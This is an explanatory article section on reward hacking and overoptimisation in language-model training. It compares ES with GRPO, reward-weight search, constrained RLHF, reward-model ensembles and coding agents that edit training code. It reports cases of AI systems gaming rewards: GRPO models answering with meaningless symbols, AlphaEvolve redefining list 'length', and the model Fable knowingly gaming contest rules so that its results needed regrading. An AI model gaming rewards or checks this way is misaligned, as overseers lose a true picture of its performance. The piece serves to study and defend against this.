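The evidence comes from training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, to give short answers. The reward was minus the difference in length, in characters, between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. It did not depend on whether the answer was right. The researchers trained the model on only two questions, a sum (3 + 5) and a puzzle about whether penguins can fly. They tested it on eight others, such as the capital of France, sampling 20 answers to each. They rescaled the reward so that 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means 2,000 characters off.

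The comparison method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. Both methods used 30 answers per prompt and ran for 1,000 iterations. GRPO was tested with eleven KL penalty strengths, including zero, while evolution strategies (ES) had no penalty. The table lists the settings with an average reward above 0.85, with standard deviations across four runs.

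| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | sometimes |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | sometimes |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none |

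With a weak penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced models that replied with short strings of meaningless symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this, but the right strength probably differs between tasks, so developers would have to search for it. Lowering GRPO's learning rate did not solve the problem, because at the lowest rates the rewards stayed close to the original model's. ES got high rewards without hacking the reward, and its results were much more consistent across runs.

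The averages exclude the runs that hacked, so the first two rows each rest on fewer than four runs, and the table doesn't show how many hacked. If one run hacked at each of those settings, and ES were equally prone to hacking, there would be a 23 per cent chance that both were among the eight GRPO runs and neither among the eight ES runs. Eight ES runs without hacking are also compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true hacking rate of up to 31 per cent. The lower KL divergence is also only suggestive, because the gap between the best ES and GRPO settings is about 1.9 standard errors.

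A bigger limitation is that the exploit in this experiment never earns more reward than a correct answer. "Paris" earns the maximum reward, and so do five random symbols. The experiment therefore tests which of two equally rewarded behaviours each method finds. It does not use a learned reward model, where the usual worry is an exploit that scores higher than any good answer.

ES may also have optimised less thoroughly than the GRPO runs that hacked. A model that answered every test question with a single meaningless symbol would score above 0.999. The best ES average, 0.919, corresponds to a mean error of 162 characters from the target length. Most ES answers scored close to 1, so a minority of long answers probably explains the shortfall, but it would be fairer to compare the methods at equal reward and include the hacking runs. Comparing them at equal KL divergence would not be enough,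 since Gao and colleagues found that different methods need very different amounts of divergence for a similar effect.

### Rare outputs

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The first is that GRPO adds randomness at every token, which gives it many chances to find an exploit. Suppose the original model replies with a meaningless symbol once in 10,000 answers. Over 1,000 iterations, with 30 answers to each of two prompts, GRPO samples 60,000 answers. These would include about six such replies even if training had not yet made them more common. Each would be the shortest in its group, and training would make it more likely.

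ES adds noise to the parameters once per candidate, and each candidate then answers with its most probable tokens. A reply that the model gives once in 10,000 answers has no effect on the score until a perturbation makes it the most probable one. This explanation fits the meaningless symbols well. But greedy decoding does not stop ES from exploiting behaviour that is already common in the model's answers, such as confident prose that the judge overrates.

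### Narrow peaks

The second explanation is that smoothing, which means averaging scores over a fixed spread of candidates, flattens narrow peaks. The argument goes back to *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which illustrated it with simple functions of two variables. In one, the path to higher scores steadily narrowed. An ES with a spread of 0.12 stopped partway because too many of its candidates fell off the path, while those with smaller spreads got further.

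The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a peak with the shape of a normal curve. If the peak has width w in each of D dimensions, averaging over candidates with spread σ multiplies its height by

(w² / (w² + σ²))^(D/2)

| Width of the peak | 1 dimension | 14 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 71% | 0.8% | almost 0 |
| 3σ | 95% | 48% | 0.5% |
| 10σ | 99.5% | 93% | 61% |

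Suppose that in a search over 14 settings, an exploit scores 1.0 on a peak of width 3σ, and an honest solution scores 0.8 on a peak of width 10σ. After averaging, the exploit scores 0.48 and the honest solution 0.75, so the honest solution ranks higher under the ES objective. If the widths are swapped, the exploit scores 0.93 and the honest solution 0.38, so averaging increases the exploit's lead from 0.2 to 0.55.

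The protection therefore depends on exploits being more fragile than good solutions, and there is little reason to expect this in general. For example, a preference for long answers can survive many small changes to a model's parameters that may break correct multi-step arithmetic, where a single wrong digit ruins the result.

For a language model, D is the number of directions in parameter space in which the exploit is fragile, which may be far smaller than the number of parameters. If D were the full 7 billion, a peak would need a width of about 71,000σ to keep half its height. If a change in only one direction can break the exploit, a width of σ is enough to keep 71 per cent of the height. Nobody has measured this for a real exploit. One test would be to add noise to the parameters of a model that has learned to hack its reward and of one that answers honestly, and compare how quickly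 their rewards fall.

Lehman and colleagues ran a test of this kind on simulated walking robots, though without reward hacking. They took ten networks trained by ES, ten by a genetic algorithm and ten by a gradient-based reinforcement-learning method, all with similar rewards, and added noise to their parameters of the size used in ES training. The ES networks kept significantly more of their reward than the others. This shows only that ES finds solutions that tolerate noise in the parameters, although Qiu and colleagues cite it as support for their claim.

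Averaging can also mislead the search. On another of Lehman and colleagues' functions, the best scores form a ring around a hole where the score is zero. With a spread of 0.16, the ES centred itself in the hole because most of its candidates landed on the ring, so a developer who kept the centre would get the function's worst score.

The protection also disappears as σ shrinks. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that, with enough candidates, the ES update matches one that compares the score at the centre with scores at nearby points. When those points are very close, the comparison measures the slope at the centre with almost no averaging. An ES that adapts its step size, such as CMA-ES, reaches this stage as it converges. In 14 dimensions, a peak that averaging reduces to 0.8 per cent of its height at the initial σ keeps 48 per cent when σ has fallen to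 a third of its initial value, and 93 per cent when it has fallen to a tenth. By then the search may be too far from that peak to find it, but it can still climb any other narrow peak close to where it is converging.

When developers use an evolution strategy in an outer loop, they can lose its protection against reward exploitation sooner if they keep the best-scoring candidate instead of the final mean, because that candidate can lie on a narrow peak away from the mean.

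### Restricted and evolutionary searches that still exploit

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example in which the effect of optimising a proxy depends heavily on where the proxy's errors lie. The example has five possible outputs and two proxies whose largest errors are the same size. The first proxy overrates outputs that are rare and poor. Selecting more and more strongly for its score eventually lowers the true reward to about 0.10, but a restricted search, which can shift the outputs only in limited ways, raises it from 0.31 to 0.60. The second proxy overrates an output that is already common, and the same restricted search then reaches a proxy reward of 0.87 but a true reward of only 0.04. The restricted search is not an evolution strategy, but a method that rarely reaches distant exploits shares its vulnerability to nearby ones.

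Evolutionary search can frequently hack rewards when it changes something other than parameters, such as programs. In AlphaEvolve, language models rewrite programs and an evaluator selects the best versions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports frequent reward hacking in its experiments with the system. In one case, the system redefined what "length" meant for a list. A separate agent that checked each set-up for known loopholes helped, but hacks remained common.

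### Drift and forgetting

Three papers from 2026 compared ES with GRPO on tasks with checkable answers. They tested two related claims, that ES learns better and changes the model less. None measured reward hacking, so they neither replicate nor contradict the conciseness result.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used Qiu and colleagues' code to compare ES with GRPO on two small models and four reasoning tasks. GRPO was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four percentage points. One of the tasks was Countdown, in which the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. Qiu and colleagues had reported a clear win for ES on this task. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in settings, GRPO software or evaluation may explain the conflicting results.

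They also found that ES damaged an existing ability. While training a model on Countdown, they tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a situation. Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best. GRPO caused no such decline.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares evolution strategies (ES) with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by training a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks. ES matched or beat GRPO when each task had its own model. When one model was trained on the tasks in turn, ES lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while GRPO raised it slightly to 78.3. On a test of following instructions, however, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

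The KL results were also mixed. On Countdown, ES moved the model's outputs less than GRPO did, as in the conciseness experiment, but ES had the lower median divergence on the task being trained in only two of the four tasks. ES also affected other tasks more. Training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by an average of 0.62 nats under ES and 0.01 under GRPO, though results varied widely between seeds. Qiu and colleagues would not have detected a shift of this kind, because they measured divergence only on short questions similar to the training ones.

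Hoy and colleagues explain the drift as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space have no effect on the task's reward, so the scores provide no guidance there, but every update still adds noise. After T iterations with N candidates, learning rate α and d parameters, the expected squared length of the change is approximately

α²Td / N

With α = 0.00075, 100 iterations, 4 billion parameters and 30 candidates, the formula gives a length of about 87, and the measured length after the first task was 87.3. After four tasks, the formula gives 173 and the measured length was 173.0. GRPO's changes had lengths of 1.0 and 1.8, so nearly all of the change under ES was unrelated to learning the tasks.

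Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), who include several of the researchers who made the original claim, argue in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* that "forgetting" is too strong a word. They found that accuracy on other tasks often recovered later in training. In one run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over 300 iterations and returned to its starting level by iteration 500. GRPO could also cause forgetting, with a large drop on school mathematics after training on logic puzzles. Across tasks and models, though, the median change on other tasks was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO.

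Their remedy, anchored weight decay, pulls the parameters a little way back towards their original values after every update. In the simplest version, the pull is proportional to the distance:

θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the original model and λ sets the strength of the pull. The alternative version moves each parameter back by a fixed amount. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points averaged over three runs, after training a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown.

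| Version of ES | Countdown | Average of six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 candidates | +45.3 | −5.2 ± 4.7 |
| 128 candidates | +48.6 | −0.6 ± 1.9 |
| 256 candidates | +48.4 | +0.3 ± 1.8 |
| 30 candidates, proportional pull | +43.8 | −1.0 ± 2.4 |
| 30 candidates, fixed pull | +44.3 | −0.9 ± 0.6 |

Both the anchor and a larger population reduce the random walk. The proportional pull removes 0.5 per cent of the accumulated change at each iteration, so the walk should level off at about 45 per cent of the length it would otherwise reach after 500 iterations. The formula predicts 48 per cent for 128 candidates without an anchor, and the two measured lengths were similar. But the anchor added only 1 to 2 per cent to the running time, whereas using 128 candidates requires over four times as many evaluations.

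Qiu and colleagues expect models trained by ES to be less likely to lose the ethical guardrails of the original model. But random drift could weaken those guardrails even if the reward has no exploit. Schweighofer and colleagues leave the effect of both ES and the anchor on safety training to future work. The anchor is unlikely to prevent reward hacking, because it still allows changes more than ten times as long as GRPO's, and GRPO's short updates were enough to produce the meaningless symbols in the conciseness experiment.

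## Searching over the weights of a combined reward

Developers can also keep the training method and change the reward. Most practical rewards add up several terms, such as correctness and brevity, and someone has to decide how much each term counts. An outer loop can search for these reward weights just as it searches for a learning rate. With k terms, the search has two levels:

inner loop: train a policy π_w to maximise the average of r_w = w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k, minus β × KL

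outer loop: choose the weights w that maximise F(π_w)

F is the outer loop's proxy score. As with the company's brevity weight earlier, it has to be separate from r_w. Suppose F were r_w, and one of the mathematics company's assistants scored 0.9 on brevity and 0.6 on correctness. With a weight of w on brevity and 1 − w on correctness, its combined score would be 0.6 + 0.3w. This is highest when w is 1, so the search would choose that weight, and the inner loop would then train for brevity alone.

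The same thing happens with other numbers, as long as the weights add up to one. For any policy, the weighted score is a straight line in w. The inner loop picks the policy with the highest line at each w, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines always has its maximum at one end. With more than two terms, the maximum is at a corner where one term has all the weight. The KL penalty lowers each policy's line by a fixed amount, so the argument still holds.

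In the following example, the company also asks teachers to rate each assistant from 0 to 1, and the KL penalty is too small to matter.

| Weight on brevity | Correctness reached | Brevity reached | Weighted score | Teachers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0 |

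A search that selects by the weighted score returns the last row, and one that selects by the teachers' ratings returns the second row. The ratings are still a proxy, so a long search over weights can overtune to them, as it can to any other score.

### The scale of the weights and the KL penalty

The ratios between the weights set the trade-off between the terms. Their overall size sets how much the reward counts against the KL penalty. If the inner loop finds the exact optimum, the trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

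(reference probability) × e^(r_w/β)

Only the ratio r_w/β matters, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their weighted rewards differ by 0.2, and β is 0.1. The answer with the higher reward then becomes e² times as likely as the other, a probability of 88 per cent. Doubling the weights makes it e⁴ times as likely, a probability of 98 per cent.

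Fixing β as a safeguard does not limit the divergence if the search can choose weights of any size. The simple solution is to make the weights sum to one and tune β separately, which also removes a redundant dimension from the search.

Some training methods discard the scale of the reward, as Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) note in *PoEM*. GRPO usually standardises the rewards within each group of answers, and DPO uses only which of two answers scored higher. Doubling all the weights then changes nothing, so β alone has to control the divergence.

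A term's influence on training also depends on how much it varies across answers. A term that gives every answer nearly the same reward has little influence, however large its average. If correctness has a standard deviation of 0.4 and brevity has one of 0.05, then with equal weights, typical differences in correctness affect the combined reward about eight times as much as typical differences in brevity.

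The formula for the optimal policy also offers a way to try out weights without training. Hamidieh and colleagues train one policy for each term and combine their probabilities:

π_w ∝ π_ref × (π₁/π_ref)^w₁ × … × (π_k/π_ref)^w_k

If the brevity policy makes an answer 4 times as likely as the reference model does, and the correctness policy makes it 9 times as likely, then giving each policy a weight of ½ makes the answer √4 × √9 = 6 times as likely before rescaling. The method approximates this by applying the rule to one token at a time.

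The researchers tested the method on mathematics problems with three combinations of correctness and length. Its predictions were within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy and 15 tokens of the length of the policy that reinforcement learning produced. The best single-term policy could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens. With policies trained on learned reward models, the combination recovered 78% to 108% of the reward gain from real training.

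This method could make an outer loop much faster, because it needs one training run per term instead of one per candidate set of weights. But most of the language models had only 0.6 billion parameters, and Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether the method predicts unintended effects. An exploit that appears only when the terms are trained together could be missing from the preview.

### From evolved rewards to rewards written by language models

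Evolution selects animals for reproductive success, but an animal learns from more immediate rewards, such as the pleasure of eating. Starting from this difference, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the optimal reward function as the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness, averaged over the environments it might meet. Fitness corresponds to F here, and it is often a poor reward because it gives a learner with limited time too little guidance. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent gains fitness only while it isn't hungry, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. A good reward function for this agent also takes thirst into account, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness.

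Later researchers automated the search. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* evolved whole reward functions as small programs, and found some that produced better learners than the task's own reward. In 2019, Faust and colleagues treated reward weights as hyperparameters. They trained populations of simulated robots with different weights and selected the weights whose robots did best on a plain task objective. This improved on their baselines, with the largest gains on the harder tasks.

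Jaderberg and colleagues, also in 2019, used population-based training to evolve the weights while the agents were still learning. Thirty agents played Capture the Flag in a video game. Each had its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and the outer loop compared agents by how often they won. The internal rewards didn't affect how a win was decided, so an agent that overvalued tagging would tend to lose and be replaced. The resulting agents won more often than strong human players. Few language-model tasks have such a clear result to use as F.

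In Eureka (Ma et al., 2024), a language model writes the reward function as code. In each round, it proposes 16 versions, and the inner loop trains a robot policy with each. The best version and its training statistics go into the prompt for the next round. The standard set-up has five rounds, or 80 training runs.

A language model can also be used for the narrower task of setting the weights. In *ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes one reward term for each user requirement, then adjusts the weights using a summary of the training logs. The requirements are numerical targets, such as zero safety violations, so F checks whether each target is met. In a simulated task with mobile units, the researchers made the penalty on energy use 500 times too large. GPT-4o took an average of 5.2 rounds to meet the requirements, and the smaller GPT-4o mini took 8.6.

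Each round produces five sets of weights, so 5.2 rounds amount to about 26 candidates. An engineer who knew which weight was off by a factor of 500 could correct it in about three tries, since 500 is less than 10³. The language model therefore probably helped mainly by working out which weight to change. The experiment was repeated only five times and did not include a numerical search such as CMA-ES for comparison.

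*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reward terms from one round to the next and builds each reward as a weighted sum of them. Each weight combines the language model's judgement with the correlation between that term's reward and the task score during training. This correlation can mislead because training raises both the task score and the terms it is optimising, so a useless term can rise alongside the task score. *MLREF* also correlates changes over time, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

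They compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent, a tree-search method, on 17 simulated robot tasks, with about 80 training runs each. On average, MLREF was 25.2 per cent better than the best alternative in locomotion and 6.6 per cent better in manipulation. But Eureka had the highest score on eight tasks, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three. MLREF's average lead comes from large gains on a few tasks, such as opening a cabinet, where it scored 0.997 against 0.701 for RF-Agent.

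Their tests also gave some evidence of overtuning. On three tasks, the researchers compared the full method with versions that had parts removed, then retrained with the chosen rewards for longer and with new seeds. The reward that scored highest in the full method's search was still its best after retraining. The reduced versions often chose rewards that had looked good during the search but did worse afterwards.

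Reward functions can also overfit to one learning algorithm and its hyperparameters. Booth, Knox and colleagues confirmed this in computational experiments in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and found the same problem when they observed experts designing rewards by trial and error. Weights that work well with one algorithm may therefore work badly with another, and a developer who changes the learning rate may have to tune the weights again.

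Booth and colleagues found that the experts also made the mistake of judging each action by itself, when reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over time. Suppose a robot earns 0.1 for each step it spends near a goal and 1 for reaching it, which ends the task. If each later step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, waiting near the goal forever is worth 10, so the robot learns not to finish. A search with a separate F would reject these weights, because F would record that the robot never reached the goal.

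### Stopping each reward where it stops helping

Fixed weights have to be chosen for a particular length of training, because each reward term can become misleading at a different point. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) instead gives each reward a target level and lets the weights change during training.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the model's wording matches a person's actual reply. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. F was the average of three other measures of word overlap and three measures of diversity.

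When the researchers trained on either reward alone, F rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with single reward models. The researchers call the reward level at which F peaks a proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, training on one also changed the other, and the best level for each depended on the level of the other. The researchers pooled the data from ten runs, fitted a surface that predicts F from the two reward levels, and used its highest point to set joint targets. In their main experiments, these were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. The joint targets worked better than the two separate peaks.

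The next step uses Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that adjust themselves to enforce a constraint. The policy stays as close as possible to the original model while bringing each reward to its target. If v_i is the current level of reward i and θ_i is its target, then after each batch

w_i ← w_i + η(θ_i − v_i)

where η is a learning rate. If METEOR is at 0.20, its weight rises by 0.03η. If intent is at 0.50, its weight falls by 0.02η. The weight can become negative, in which case training pushes the reward back down. In practice, the program also squeezes the weights into a fixed range to keep them stable.

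The researchers compared three versions:

| Main goal | Condition on each reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the original model | Equal to its target | Best final score |
| Stay close to the original model | At least its target | Nearly as good, but intent rose past its target |
| Maximise the weighted rewards | At most its target | Worse and less stable |

The first two versions also beat ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed weights and a KL penalty. The comparison was fair because the researchers used ten trial runs to pick the fixed weights and ten to find the targets. Raising or lowering the targets by 10 per cent made the results worse. When training ran three times as long, the version with exact targets held up better than fixed weights, although one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the usual length.

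Finding the targets still took ten runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried searching for them within a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which needs no gradients. With two targets, the method keeps a triangle of candidate pairs, trains the policy to reach each pair, and measures F at each one. It then reflects the worst pair through the midpoint of the other two to get the next candidate. If the worst pair is (0.44, 0.20) and the others are (0.46, 0.22) and (0.48, 0.20), the next candidate is (0.50, 0.22). The triangle stretches when the new pair scores very well and shrinks when it scores badly.

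This search gave strong results in 256,000 training steps, whereas ten tuning runs and a final run take about 1.4 million. The search sometimes settled on a local optimum. The program also stores the value of F at each pair of weights and reuses it when the search returns to nearly the same pair, so a bad pair that scored well by luck can remain a corner of the triangle.

The success may depend on an easy starting point. The range of achievable targets was small, and the researchers placed the first triangle near the original model's reward levels, so it could already contain a decent pair. They also tested BLEU as a third reward and beat fixed weights with one-third of the training steps. But BLEU is one of the six measures in F, so the model was trained on part of its evaluation score.

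F was a weak stand-in for human judgement. The researchers chose a score that would peak and then fall on both rewards. In one sample conversation, a patient complains of a sore throat and a headache. A reply that began "What's wrong with your food?" scored 0.67, the second-highest of the five replies they list from methods with given weights or targets.

The multiplier method's convergence guarantees also apply only to the average of the policies over training, not to the final policy, and the weights can keep oscillating. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses convergence of the final policy with a modified update. However, its thresholds are minimum requirements, so they don't stop a reward from rising too far.

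In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) retested the constrained method with learned reward models and a larger gold reward model. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Two policies with the same proxy reward can therefore differ in quality, so a developer still has to check F after the policy has reached its targets.

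### Combining whole reward models

The terms in a combined reward can also be several reward models that all try to measure the same thing. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same preference data with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score, called worst-case optimisation
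- the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models, which penalises disagreement

Suppose five reward models score three answers, and the multiple of the variance is 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Fools one model | 3.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Fools all five | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

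The mean is a weighted sum with equal weights, so one model's large error can still give an exploit the highest score. Taking the lowest score is like choosing the weights separately for each answer to make its combined score as low as possible. This and the variance penalty both reject the answer that only one model overrates, but no combination rejects the one that all five overrate.

The models' scores also need a common zero before you compare them. Otherwise, a model that scores everything high never gives the lowest score.

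Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. Neither conservative method over-optimised in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

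Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The conservative methods alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. An ensemble therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point before the reward becomes unreliable.

Dai and colleagues got less encouraging results with ensembles of four models. Over-optimisation continued during reinforcement learning, and they suggest that all the models overrated the same unfamiliar answers. Models with the same training data and pretrained base are likely to share many errors. More seeds help an ensemble detect errors specific to one training run, but they can't add judgements that are missing from the data.

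Dai and colleagues try to keep the policy away from unfamiliar answers. They add a second output to the reward model to predict which tokens are plausible in the preference data, and during training they assign the lowest possible value to the others. In their tests, this method gave the highest gold reward with all three proxy sizes. It doesn't help with familiar answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

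Running five reward models during training takes five times the memory and computation for scoring. Averaging the models' parameters into a single network avoids this, and works best when the models start from the same pretrained network and remain similar. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) also use a single model, but theirs estimates its own uncertainty. The model learns non-negative factors and their weights from the preference data, and its score is the weighted sum of those factors. They report less over-optimisation than with standard reward models. Because the weights come from the preference data, they can still reflect biases that most of the judgements share.

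### Retraining the reward model between rounds

New preference data can correct errors that all the existing models share. In iterated training, developers collect judgements on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied preferences for 1,000 prompts in each round, and most results cover eight random seeds.

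Every round of retraining reduced the gap between the proxy and gold scores, though the gains shrank after the third. Without retraining, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, the gold score stayed above zero even at high divergence, but some over-optimisation remained.

Pooling the preference data from every round worked best. It beat training on only the latest round's data and training on a sample from all the rounds that was no larger than one round's data. The sample did only slightly better than the latest data, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having up to four times as many comparisons, and little from their variety.

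Combining the reward models from different rounds was less useful. With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the parameters clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, the mean and worst-case scores both worked better, and by the fourth round they came close to pooling the data. These ensembles differ from Coste and colleagues' because each model was trained on a different policy's answers. The first round's model was not trained on any of the fourth policy's answers, so including it can make the combined score less accurate as well as more cautious.

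The starting point for each new policy also mattered, and restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting partway between the original model and the previous policy produced steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. A better reward model therefore doesn't automatically repair a policy that has already exploited an earlier one.

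### Choosing a reward model by benchmark accuracy

Developers often choose between existing reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark, which is the share of answer pairs where the model gives the higher score to the answer that human judges preferred. This takes much less compute than training a policy with each model. But the benchmark tests the reward model on a fixed set of answers, whereas training moves the policy towards whichever answers the reward model scores highest.

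Suppose a reward model ranks 10,000 possible answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst one at the top. It misorders only 9,999 of the roughly 50 million pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is 99.98 per cent. If all the answers are equally likely, best-of-n sampling returns the worst answer about 1 per cent of the time with 100 samples and about 63 per cent with 10,000.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) analysed this gap in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They proved that a sufficiently low error on test data guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions can still lead to a very poor one. This happens mainly because optimisation moves the policy away from the answers in the test data.

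Dai and colleagues took answers produced during reinforcement learning, paired each with the original model's answer, and checked whether the proxy agreed with the gold reward model. It agreed 75.9 per cent of the time when every token was plausible under the proxy's training data, and 58.1 per cent otherwise. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the proxy lost about two-thirds of its advantage over chance on the less familiar answers. These answers also became more common as training continued.

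Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten leaves its benchmark result unchanged but has the same effect on training as dividing β by ten, unless the training method discards the scale. In 2025, Razin and colleagues showed that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy usually produces.

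Models at the top of a leaderboard may not make a good ensemble either. Hamidieh and colleagues used four reward models that rank highly on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and found that they largely agreed. If the models also make the same mistakes, a worst-case score gives little protection.

Benchmark accuracy is therefore more useful for discarding weak reward models than for choosing among good ones. For the final choice, the company could treat the reward model as another setting in the outer loop, train a policy with each finalist, and have teachers rate the answers. Best-of-n sampling is an easier check because it needs no training, but it may not produce the answers that cause trouble later. With 16 samples, it moves only about 1.8 nats from the original model, while some of Wolf and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs moved more than 200. Reinforcement learning needs more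 divergence for the same effect, but the gap is so large that passing a best-of-16 test is only weak evidence that a reward model will remain reliable during full training.

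## Coding agents that search over training code

An outer loop that tunes learning rates or reward weights works through a list of settings that developers wrote in advance. A coding agent can change the training program itself. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a simple version of this search, called autoresearch. The loop repeats four steps:

1. The agent reads the training program and the record of earlier experiments, and makes one change.
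2. It runs the program for a fixed time.
3. An evaluator scores the trained model.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

According to the website techntrek (2026), Karpathy's agent can edit only the training script. It can't change the data loading or the evaluator, or install new software. The loop completes about 12 experiments an hour and scores them by validation bits per byte, the same metric used in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison of nine search methods.

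Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy left the loop running for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made a small language model train faster. The same 20 changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11 per cent. The speed-up on the larger model is better evidence that the changes work, because the loop keeps lucky changes as well as good ones. If none of the 700 edits had any effect and each score had independent random noise, the search would still produce about six new best scores. Luck in the first search can't easily explain the speed-up on the larger model, although this result doesn't show which of the 20 changes produced it.

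### What a program can contain

A program can contain the answers to the evaluation questions, as in the earlier example of the mathematics company's coding agent. It can also calculate its own score incorrectly.

Agents that write code can find improvements that a search over a network's settings can't. In *MAGNET*, for example, Kim and Park (2026) used a research loop to improve a system that flags unsafe videos. After 690 experiments with one type of neural network failed to beat a set of hand-written rules, the loop switched to models that took the rules' output as an input and learned when it was wrong. But Kim and Park scored about 5,000 configurations on the same 592 videos, and also used those videos to analyse errors, choose the model and decide when to stop. They warn that this risks overfitting, so the reported rise in balanced accuracy from 95.0 to 98.5 per cent is probably exaggerated.

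Many research agents write the code that scores their own work, so their search can select a program that scores well only because of an unintended bug. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a research agent built mainly at Meta, describes a program that had to predict which of three outcomes would occur. The program stored the correct outcomes as words but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of exactly zero, whatever the predictions were. A search that relied on this score would keep the broken program as its incumbent permanently, because no other program could have a lower error.

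A single program can also contain both real improvements and exploits. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier in the shortest time. Anthropic's model Fable cut the record from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds with a real improvement. It also gamed the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to do substantial regrading to find out how much of the speed-up was real.

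### Hidden evaluation on Kaggle tasks

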